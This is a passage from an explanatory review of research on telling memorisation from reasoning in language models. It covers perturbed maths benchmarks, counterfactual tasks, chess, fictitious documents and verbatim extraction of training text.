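| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | Yes | Weak arithmetic |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | Yes | Difficulty following a format while solving the problem |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | Yes | Learned patterns |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | Yes | Learned patterns |
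| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | No | Larger numbers, at least in part |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | No | Larger numbers, at least in part |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0% | 22.8% | No | Larger numbers, at least in part |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | No | Difficulty keeping track of quantities |

A drop in accuracy can lose statistical significance after adjusting for number size even if number size explains little of it. Phi-3.5-mini's odds of solving a variant were 0.33 times its odds of solving an original, and adjusting for number size raised this ratio substantially, to 0.59. For Gemma-2B, the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the estimated drop remained. Gemma-2B's drop lost significance mainly because it was already close to the threshold.

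#### Changing the worked examples

The suggested explanations come from a further experiment, in which Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions to the eight worked examples in four ways. One version used different wording, and another set out the given quantities, the goal and the solution under separate headings. The other two gave the solutions as Python programs, so that the model would write a program and a computer would do the arithmetic.

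When Phi-2 wrote programs to solve the problems, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Its 20-point drop disappeared, which suggests that arithmetic errors had caused it. But adjusting for number size had removed little of Phi-2's disadvantage, raising the odds ratio only from 0.23 to 0.31. Writing programs may also have made Phi-2 less likely to reproduce memorised prose solutions, so memory could still have contributed to the drop.

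Gemma-2B still did worse on the variants with the new wording, but not with the headings, which suggests that it had trouble matching each number to what it stood for. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer when the format was unfamiliar. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B did significantly worse on the variants only with the original examples, and larger numbers did not explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data for these two models alone.

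Even these two cases are uncertain, because the explanation rests on ruling out a few others. With headings in the examples, Gemma-2-9B scored 72.0% on the originals and 71.2% on the variants. The gap nearly closed because the score on the variants rose by 10 points, while the score on the originals rose by 3. If the model's earlier success on the originals had depended on recall triggered by the familiar format, its score on them should have fallen. The headings may instead have helped it organise its solutions.

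#### Small changes and strong models

In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) gradually increased the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted reasoning errors separately from arithmetic errors. Arithmetic errors rose steadily as the numbers grew. At the lowest level of change, Gemma 2 2B made reasoning errors in 6% more of the problems than on the originals, and Mistral 7B in 4% more. The difference was about 1% for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, while Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini made slightly fewer reasoning errors. The researchers saw a possible sign of contamination in some models, but the pattern isn't general.

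Długosz and colleagues left out GPT-4o, o1-preview and the two other OpenAI models, partly because of the cost. They tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters or newer than the original study, so their analysis does not cover the frontier models of 2024 or 2026. In the original results, none of the four OpenAI models lost more than 3.3 points when names and numbers changed, and o1-mini gained 1.5. At 95% accuracy, a score on 100 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so neither study gives good evidence of a drop in the strongest models.

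### When the old method stops working

GSM8K had become too easy to reveal much about strong models. The competition problems that Huang and colleagues used for *MATH-Perturb* in February 2025 are much harder. Twelve doctoral students made the edits by hand, simple ones that leave the original method usable and hard ones that do not. The 18 models wrote out their reasoning but could not run programs. Besides o1-mini, whose scores appear in an earlier section, they included:

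| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2% | 28.7% | 14.3% |

Average accuracy across all 18 models fell by 2.5 points after simple edits and by 20 points after hard ones. Every model lost between 5 and 32 points on the hard edits. The average loss on simple edits came mainly from problems in MATH's public training set, so memorisation of those problems is a plausible cause.

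The hard edits make the problems more difficult as well as less familiar, so the 20 points can't be used to measure memorisation. Huang and colleagues instead looked for memorisation in the errors, focusing on problems that a model had solved in an easier version. They found models that carried on as if an original condition still applied, and models that used the original technique without checking whether it suited the new problem. They call this a new form of memorisation, in which a model memorises a method and applies it blindly.

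One original problem asks for all whole numbers *n* for which ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5. The hard edit replaces the 4 with 9 and the 2 inside the second pair of brackets with 3, and asks for the smallest solution. The edited equation has two solutions, 10 and 13, so the answer is 10. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini found both solutions correctly but gave both as its answer, as if the question still asked for all of them. The mathematics was right each time, so lack of skill does not explain the error. Recall is a natural explanation because the answer fits the original question, although a careless reader could make the same error without having seen the original.

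Outright repetition was rare. For all but three models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits gave the original problem's answer. The exceptions were o1-mini and two Gemini models, which made few errors in total. Only one model, Gemma-2-9B, wrote practically the same response to the original and the edited problem, and it did so only once.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model with the simple edits, where the old method still works. With the hard edits, it helped models solve some problems they had failed but also made them fail others they had solved, and the net gain for most models was under 5 points. A worked solution in the prompt can therefore mislead a model in much the same way as one seen in training.

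### Writing fresh problems

Researchers can also avoid familiar questions by writing entirely new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitate GSM8K. They used no language models in the writing and kept the problems private, with a commitment to release them by June 2025 at the latest. The comparison is not strictly a perturbation test, because no new problem is an altered copy of an old one. It works only if the two sets are equally hard, and the researchers went to some trouble over this:

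- They matched the estimated number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, which guards against the problem of larger numbers.
- They showed people four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.1 for GSM8K and 4.4 for GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier.
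- They tested two older models that they believed had never seen GSM8K. These did about equally well on both sets.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Models from the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while frontier models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no loss. Both sets have over 1,000 problems, so the difference between two scores near 85% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a drop of 8 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

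Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, yet it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. So its GSM8K score was inflated, but it had also learned to solve problems. The drop is a reason to doubt that weak arithmetic explains all of its trouble with the variants in *GSM-Symbolic*.

To see whether contamination caused the losses, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the relation was loose (a rank correlation of 0.36). Math-Shepherd, which had a very large loss, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and lost almost no accuracy, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data.

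A model can thus be overfitted to a benchmark without having seen its questions, for example if its developers trained it on similar problems or chose among several versions by their scores on the benchmark. A strong model can also have seen the questions without depending on them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a clear drop in accuracy, and it seems unlikely that its developers kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that the larger model had learned to solve such problems anyway.

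### The largest reported gap

Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) reported the largest losses in an earlier study, *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*. They rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems as small programs that generate new versions. Their benchmark, Functional MATH, gave a model credit for a problem only if it solved the original and three new versions. GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the original problems but only 541 by this stricter standard, a relative loss of 58%. The other models lost up to 80%. Srivastava and colleagues call this loss the reasoning gap, and take 0% to mean true reasoning and 100% to mean full memorisation.

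The gap is larger when problems that the researchers could not vary are excluded. The "new" versions of these problems were identical to the originals, and they made up 239 of GPT-4's 541 successes. Without them, GPT-4 continued to solve only 302 of 1,060 problems, a loss of 72%.

Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap was already close to its final size with a single new version. The requirement to succeed four times, which an unreliable model would often fail to meet, therefore explains little of the gap. GPT-4 seems to have solved some kinds of problem consistently and others only in their original form.

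The new versions sometimes differed from the originals in difficulty. One original problem has two spinners, with small numbers such as 2, 3, 4 and 5, and asks for the probability that their product is a two-digit even number. The program that creates new versions of this problem can generate questions about products of up to ten digits. It can also list more than four numbers for a spinner that the text describes as having four sections. GPT-4 replied that none of the three new versions had a solution, and Srivastava and colleagues inferred that its correct answer to the original had been spurious. But the new versions may have been harder or faulty, which would explain GPT-4's replies at least as well.

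Srivastava and colleagues did not ask the models to reason step by step, and they expected better prompting to narrow the gap between original and altered problems. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 solved 26% of the originals. A model that has to answer at once has little chance to work out a new problem, so memorising the answer helps it more.

Huang and colleagues found nothing like these gaps in *MATH-Perturb* and took this as a sign that newer models are more robust. Greater robustness may be part of the reason, but GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of GPT-4, solved 57.0% of their original problems and 55.2% after simple edits, a relative loss of 3%. Most of the difference between 58% and 3% probably comes from how the two groups wrote, prompted and scored their tests.

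## Does familiar content help in language, code, chess and document questions?

Familiar material helps models in many kinds of task, even when the question itself is new. Edited mathematics problems still involve ordinary arithmetic and everyday situations. Researchers in other fields have changed more: the rules of a task, the spelling of a language, the arrangement of a chessboard, or the people and places in an article. Models nearly always did worse on the unfamiliar version. Some of these drops in performance have little to do with remembering a question, and some occur because the unfamiliar version is harder.

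### The same task under unusual rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They changed a rule in each of 11 tasks but kept the general procedure the same.

One task was adding two-digit numbers. People normally write numbers in base 10, with the digits 0 to 9. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so nine is written as 10. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where 5 + 6 makes one nine and two units, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same in both bases.

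These are some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program returns | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
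| Naming a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Deciding whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |

Wu and colleagues checked that the models had understood the new rules. For example, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time when asked which number comes next in base 9. On most tasks the models still did better than chance under the changed rules, although the chess result was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and that ordinary test scores remain useful.

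GPT-4 had probably learned a way of adding that worked well in base 10 but transferred badly to base 9, rather than just storing the sums. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough to memorise, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. GPT-4 still got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, compared with 14.6% in base 9. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its two-digit score in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, so it could learn most of what it lacked without further training.

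Difficulty does not explain the gap in addition well. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. If unfamiliar digits or extra carrying were the whole problem, base 8 should have been about as hard as base 9. It is less clear whether difficulty explains the gap in the melody task, because a musician might need the extra step of recalling the tune in its usual key before transposing it.

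These models date from early 2023, but some later ones had similar trouble. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) took two small models trained by reinforcement learning and tested them on questions with rules that contradict known facts. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%.

### Programs that people have copied thousands of times

In code, the best evidence that a model was recalling particular solutions comes from the trial in *DS-1000*. Codex gave the original solution in 36% of cases after an edit that changed the task. The 20 problems came from a popular set of exercises for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Solutions to these exercises appear several thousand times on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

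Codex solved 72.5% of the original exercises, 50.8% after changes to the wording or surrounding code, and 23.6% after changes to the task. The researchers then made similar edits to the benchmark's own problems, which came from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Accuracy on these fell by only 3.4 points after the first kind of edit and 9.0 points after the second. The researchers attribute the smaller drops to these solutions having fewer copies online. That fits both sets of results, but 20 problems is a small sample, and the two collections also differ in other ways.

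A whole programming language can also be unfamiliar. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five recent models 80 programming problems to solve in Python, JavaScript and esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or experiments and seldom use for real work. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language.

The perfect scores in Python show that the models could solve the problems. But esoteric languages are often awkward by design. In Befunge-98, the language with the best result, a program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction. An experienced programmer would struggle with that too, so the 89-point gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Wu and colleagues' version of Python, where list positions start at 1, is a fairer comparison because several real languages count that way. On programming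 problems where the difference matters, GPT-4's success rate at writing programs fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

### Languages in disguised spelling

A problem in a linguistics olympiad, a contest for school students, gives phrases with translations from a language that contestants probably don't know. Contestants must work out the language's rules and use them to translate new phrases. A model that already knows the language can skip working out the rules.

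To prevent that, *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised the spelling of 82 problems from the UK competition. The researchers replaced letters systematically, in up to six ways per problem, while keeping the patterns needed for the solution. In Turkish, for instance, the ending that means "without" has four forms, each of which goes with a pair of vowels. Words whose last vowel is e or i take -siz, and those whose last vowel is o or u take -suz. A disguise could swap one pair for another, but splitting a pair would hide the rule. The researchers also removed the names of the languages.

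The best scores fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the disguised ones. Knowledge of the languages explains at least part of the fall. When Khouja and colleagues removed information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions but only 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Among the harder problems, scores tended to fall more for languages with more speakers. Disguising a problem in Japanese lowered the score by 59 points, and disguising one in Italian lowered it by 57.

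Memorised answers can't explain all of this. The researchers also tested some of the models on five problems from 2025 that the competition had not yet put online, and disguising them lowered scores by a similar amount. A leave-out test that removed an old olympiad problem from the training data would miss much of the advantage, because the data would still include other text in the same language.

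Strange spelling can also make a problem harder for someone who doesn't know the language. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to original or disguised versions of six fairly easy problems, and scores were 5.7 points lower on the disguised ones. On the same six problems, the models lost 8.6 points on average, but the reasoning models lost only 5.8. Odd spelling could therefore account for the reasoning models' whole loss on easy problems. Losing the benefit of knowing the language could explain more of the 11-point fall on the full benchmark, but nobody has measured how much people lose on the harder problems.

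Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by its worst result across spellings, which lowered GPT-5's score from 48% to 29%. They took this as a sign of brittle reasoning, but taking the worst of several attempts would lower any unreliable solver's score, even if every spelling were equally familiar.

Models have since become much better at such problems. *The IOL-AI Challenge* used new problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, and members of the official jury marked the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal. The low scores in *LINGOLY-TOO* therefore no longer reflect what the best models can do, although it is still unknown how much Claude Opus 4.8's score would drop if the spelling changed.

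### From common openings to random chess positions

Chess offers a way to vary familiarity by degrees. Players have studied and published the common openings for centuries, while most possible positions have never occurred in a game. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on 500 positions of each of three kinds:

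- **Common openings** had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
- **Random-move positions** came from ten random legal moves by each side and were absent from the database.
- **Random placements** had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a chess program, measured in hundredths of a pawn how much each move worsened the player's position. The best move loses nothing, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum.

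| Model | Measure | Common openings | Random moves | Random placements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Illegal moves | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| | Average loss | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | Illegal moves | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| | Average loss | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| | Average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
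| Claude Opus 4.6 | Illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| | Average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Gemini and Claude ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. The GPT-5 figures are for moves written in a different notation, so small differences between models mean little. However, every model declined in the same order.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence. They argue that finding a good move may be harder in a strange position, but the rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should not break them more often there.

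The argument is weaker than it looks, because the player to move was in check in 54% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the common openings. A player in check must get the king out of danger, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random placements where it was in check, but in only 0.9% of the others. So with moderate reasoning, it almost always made legal moves on boards that were probably unlike any it had seen, unless it was in check.

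Unfamiliarity still seems to matter for models that answer with little or no reasoning. Even when positions in check are excluded, every model made more illegal moves in random placements than after random moves. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 32.7% to 51.7%. Claude's 72.0% is inflated for another reason, because 200 of its 500 answers on random placements hit a length limit and most of those counted as illegal. Among its complete answers, 54.3% were illegal.

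The fall in move quality is harder to interpret. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program that learned by playing against itself, made no illegal moves, but its average loss also rose, from 4 in common openings to 54 in random placements. Random placements may be harder to play, or they may be unfamiliar to Leela too. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on these positions, and they accept that their design cannot separate familiarity from other differences between the positions.

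They also report that reasoning widened the gap in relative terms. GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times as high in random placements as in common openings with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times as high with moderate reasoning. But the absolute gap shrank from nearly 800 to under 300. The ratio grew mainly because GPT-5's loss in the openings was already close to zero, so even a small improvement there had a large effect on it.

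### Real articles and invented ones

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) has the closest match between familiar and unfamiliar material. It uses 100 Wikipedia texts on well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, with 12 questions on each. Each text has ten fictitious versions that keep the sentences but replace the names, numbers and dates. An earlier benchmark, *SynthWorlds* (2025), also pairs real and invented worlds, and calls the difference in performance the "knowledge advantage".

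Replacing details throughout an article can produce nonsense, so the researchers used rules for each text. For example, if the original reported 9 injured and 5 dead, for a total of 14 casualties, the new numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in the same order, and lifespans had to be realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, rules and invented names. Fifteen people then checked the material, which took about 200 hours, and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

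One fictitious text describes a country called Velanthor, which was liberated in 1938 and adopted its current system of government, the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council", in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events, and the answer is 11. The wording closely follows Wikipedia's article on France, which was liberated in 1944 and founded its Fifth Republic in 1958, so the answer for France would be 14.

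Each text had twelve questions, three for each of four types: finding a fact stated in the text, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and another kind of inference. Within each type, the answer to one question changed with the details and the answer to another stayed the same. The third question could not be answered from the text, and the model was supposed to recognise this. The prompt told models to use only the document.

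The table gives accuracy on all 1,200 questions and the drop on the reasoning questions whose answers changed. The last column gives the average share of a model's errors on those questions that repeated the real-world answer:

| Model | Real texts | Fictitious texts | Drop on reasoning questions with changed answers | Errors repeating the real answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 7.8 points | 2.0% |
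| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 8.0 points | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 6.6 points | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 7.0 points | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 6.5 points | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 6.5 points | 1.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 8.1 points | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 6.6 points | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 7.8 points | 2.5% |

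All nine drops on the reasoning questions are statistically significant. The overall drops are smaller, partly because the texts' details mattered less for questions with unchanged answers or no answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by 3.4 points, but its error rate rose by about 80%, from 4.3% on real texts to 7.7% on fictitious ones. That increase could matter to someone who uses a model to read reports on obscure companies.

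#### Where the losses occurred

Scores fell most on inference questions, by 7.4 to 15.7 points, and less on arithmetic, by 1.4 to 7.2 points. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that models get more training in arithmetic, and that inference questions follow less regular patterns.

All nine models also did worse on the fictitious version when the answer was stated in the text and changed with the details. They lost 5.5 points on average, not much less than the 7.2 points they lost on the reasoning questions. Some of the loss may therefore come from finding or copying unfamiliar names and numbers, which most reasoning questions also require.

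When the answer stayed the same, the effect on reasoning questions was smaller and less consistent, ranging from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Only three models showed a significant drop.

#### What the errors rule out

A model that ignored the fictitious text and answered from memory would say 14 years for Velanthor. Tighidet and colleagues call the idea that models answer this way the strong parametric shortcut hypothesis, after the parameters that hold a model's knowledge. Their results are strong evidence against it, because by their measure only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors on reasoning questions repeated the real answer. On the Velanthor question, OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered 9, which is wrong for both countries.

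The true share of errors that repeat the real answer could be somewhat higher, because the published figures seem to be averages over questions, not over errors, and in a follow-up experiment the researchers counted questions without any errors as zero. But direct recall still can't be the main source of any of these models' errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 2.0% over 300 questions is equivalent to about six questions on which every error repeated the real answer. With ten versions of each question, that is at most about 60 of its 325 errors, or 18%. The limit is lower for every other model.

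The invented names might have given the models nothing to trigger a memory, so the researchers restored the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only about 2% to 3% across the four models they tested this way.

This error analysis can detect recall only when it produces a wrong answer. Memory may also help a model get the real version right. If the model misreads a date in the article on France, it may still answer 14 from memory. It has no memory of Velanthor to draw on, so the same misreading leads to a different number. Familiar content could also help without any memory of the answer, for example by making it easier to keep track of who did what. Tighidet and colleagues do not claim to know which mechanism is at work.

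OLMo's training data are public, so it is possible to count how often each name appears in them. For OLMo 3 7B Think, texts with more frequent names did not show larger drops, and the correlation was −0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero. But all 100 subjects are famous, which leaves little room to compare familiar names with obscure ones.

#### More reasoning did not close the gap

GPT-OSS 20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. Tighidet and colleagues tried all of them:

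| Reasoning effort | Real texts | Fictitious texts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 points |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 points |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 points |

Accuracy on both kinds of text rose at medium effort and fell slightly at high effort. The gap between the two kinds was significant at all three settings, but the differences between the three gaps were too small to rule out chance.

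The two OLMo models had similar results. On reasoning questions, the version that writes out its reasoning scored 15.0 points higher than the other on real texts and 12.6 points higher on fictitious ones. It did correctly calculate the 11 years for Velanthor by subtracting one date from the other.

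## How does this differ from reproducing training text word for word?

Leave-out and perturbation tests check whether a model needs a familiar text to succeed, while verbatim extraction checks whether it can recite the text. In an extraction test, a researcher gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether it outputs the true continuation. Studies of privacy and copyright rely heavily on this test because it requires no retraining and its results are easy to understand. It can provide good evidence that a model has stored a passage, but it reveals little about how the model answers questions.

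### The definition and three regularities

Most later studies follow a definition from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which divides a training passage into an opening of k tokens and a continuation. The continuation is extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when given the opening and choosing the most probable token at each step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. In the paper's experiments, the continuation was always 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. Carlini and colleagues preferred this definition to counterfactual memorisation because a leave-out test would have required training hundreds or thousands of models.

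They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, on text from its own training data and found three regularities:

- **Model size.** A model ten times as large could complete about 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Repetition.** The more often a passage appeared in the training data, the more likely it was to be extractable.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model could complete 33% of the passages from an opening of 50 tokens and 65% from an opening of 450.

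All three relationships are roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the number of copies, for instance, adds about the same number of percentage points. The percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the training data as a whole.

Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could explain the effect of size. To check, Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, whereas a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones. This check is in effect a leave-out test with one model on each side, but it is rough because the models differ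 in much more than whether they trained on these passages, and GPT-2's training data may have included some of them.

### What newer measurements add

The original test gives a yes or no for each passage, but chatbots usually choose their tokens partly at random, so they may produce a passage on some attempts and not on others. Researchers now often calculate the probability of the whole continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

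> P(s | p) = P(s<sub>1</sub> | p) × P(s<sub>2</sub> | p, s<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(s<sub>50</sub> | p, s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>49</sub>)

If a model assigns each token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of only about 0.5%. A continuation of this length therefore has a noticeable probability only if the model assigns a very high probability to nearly every token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) used this method to confirm that extraction increases with model size and repetition.

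In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for word-for-word reproduction of text from 200 books. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. About 43% of the *Harry Potter* text lay in continuations that the model would produce at least half the time. For another novel, *Sandman Slim*, the figure was 0.12%. A much smaller model, Pythia 12B, reached 0.26% on that novel, so larger models don't memorise more of every text.

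Average memorisation rates also depend on how they are measured. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions earlier estimates that models memorise 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences, and notes that these are averages for particular procedures, models and datasets.

#### Text that extraction misses

Exact matching can miss text that a model has stored. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counted continuations within five small edits of the original. For one passage, the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a near copy was 86%.

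Tests for exact reproduction can also miss weaker traces of training. In the *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues found that a model predicted planted Wikipedia passages measurably better when its training data contained four copies, but a measure based on exact reproduction showed no difference until there were 16.

How much training text a model reproduces also depends on the prompt. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared three open models' outputs with their full training data. Between 0.14% and 0.52% of outputs were copies at least 50 tokens long when the prompt was the opening of a training document, compared with at most 0.03% when it was an ordinary sentence that was not in the training data. With no prompt, or only one common word, the models generally reproduced about as much training text as they did after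 training openings, but most of what they reproduced in these cases was licences, code and templates.

#### Text that only looks memorised

Short passages cause the opposite error, because a good model can guess ten tokens without having memorised them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. It completed 7.54% of ten-token continuations from its training data, but also 1.84% of comparable ones it had not trained on. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

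Their remedy is to compare each passage with N similar passages that the model cannot have seen. Each passage gets a score, such as the probability of its continuation, and the comparison produces a p-value:

> p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage in question, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A researcher who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% can count the passage as memorised. The calculation is valid only if the other passages are unseen and otherwise comparable, which can be hard to ensure. A passage that fails the test may still have been stored in a way this prompt doesn't reveal.

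This matched comparison tests one model on different texts, while a leave-out test compares different models on the same text. The matched comparison takes much less compute, but it requires finding a second text that is equally predictable, which a leave-out test does not.

For 50-token continuations from books, the comparison sets very low thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B, between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>. A continuation can pass such a threshold even if nobody would ever see the model produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model would almost certainly output it within a realistic number of attempts.

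### Completing a passage that was not in the training data

A model can complete a long passage exactly without having trained on that passage, because training on near-duplicates can be enough. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted passages from the training data and retrained the model, which could still complete up to 40% of them. The share was about the same for models with between 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned models on heavily altered copies of a recent text, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. Some of these models could then complete the original word for word.

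*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the deletion experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model. Many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions.

A completion is therefore weak evidence that a particular document was in the training data, but much stronger evidence that the content appeared there somewhere. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report that Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still complete four short passages from one such book. The passages were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources. No passage unique to the book came close to counting as extracted.

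Invented documents provide a cleaner check because no other copies exist. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models completed almost none of the documents before fine-tuning. Afterwards, they could complete the ones they had trained on, but still almost none of the others.

Morris and colleagues found a case in which extracting training text was no evidence that a model had memorised it. They trained small models on text with duplicates removed. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so predictability explained all the successes. This doesn't conflict with the results for *Harry Potter*, which people quote all over the internet. In both cases, the evidence for memorisation is how much more often a model completes training text than comparable unseen text.

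### The three tests side by side

| | Verbatim extraction | Leave-out test | Perturbation test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **What varies** | Nothing in the basic test; in a matched comparison, whether the model trained on the text | Whether the training data include the example | The wording or details of the question |
| **What researchers measure** | Whether the model outputs the true continuation, or how probable it is | The difference in average performance | Whether the answer stays the same or changes as it should |
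| **Access needed** | A finished model and passages from its training data, often also the model's probabilities | Control over training and the means to train more than one model | Answers from a finished model |
| **Effect of more copies in training** | Extraction becomes more likely | The score falls, unless the researcher leaves out all copies together | A stored answer becomes more likely, but the result also depends on the model's skill |
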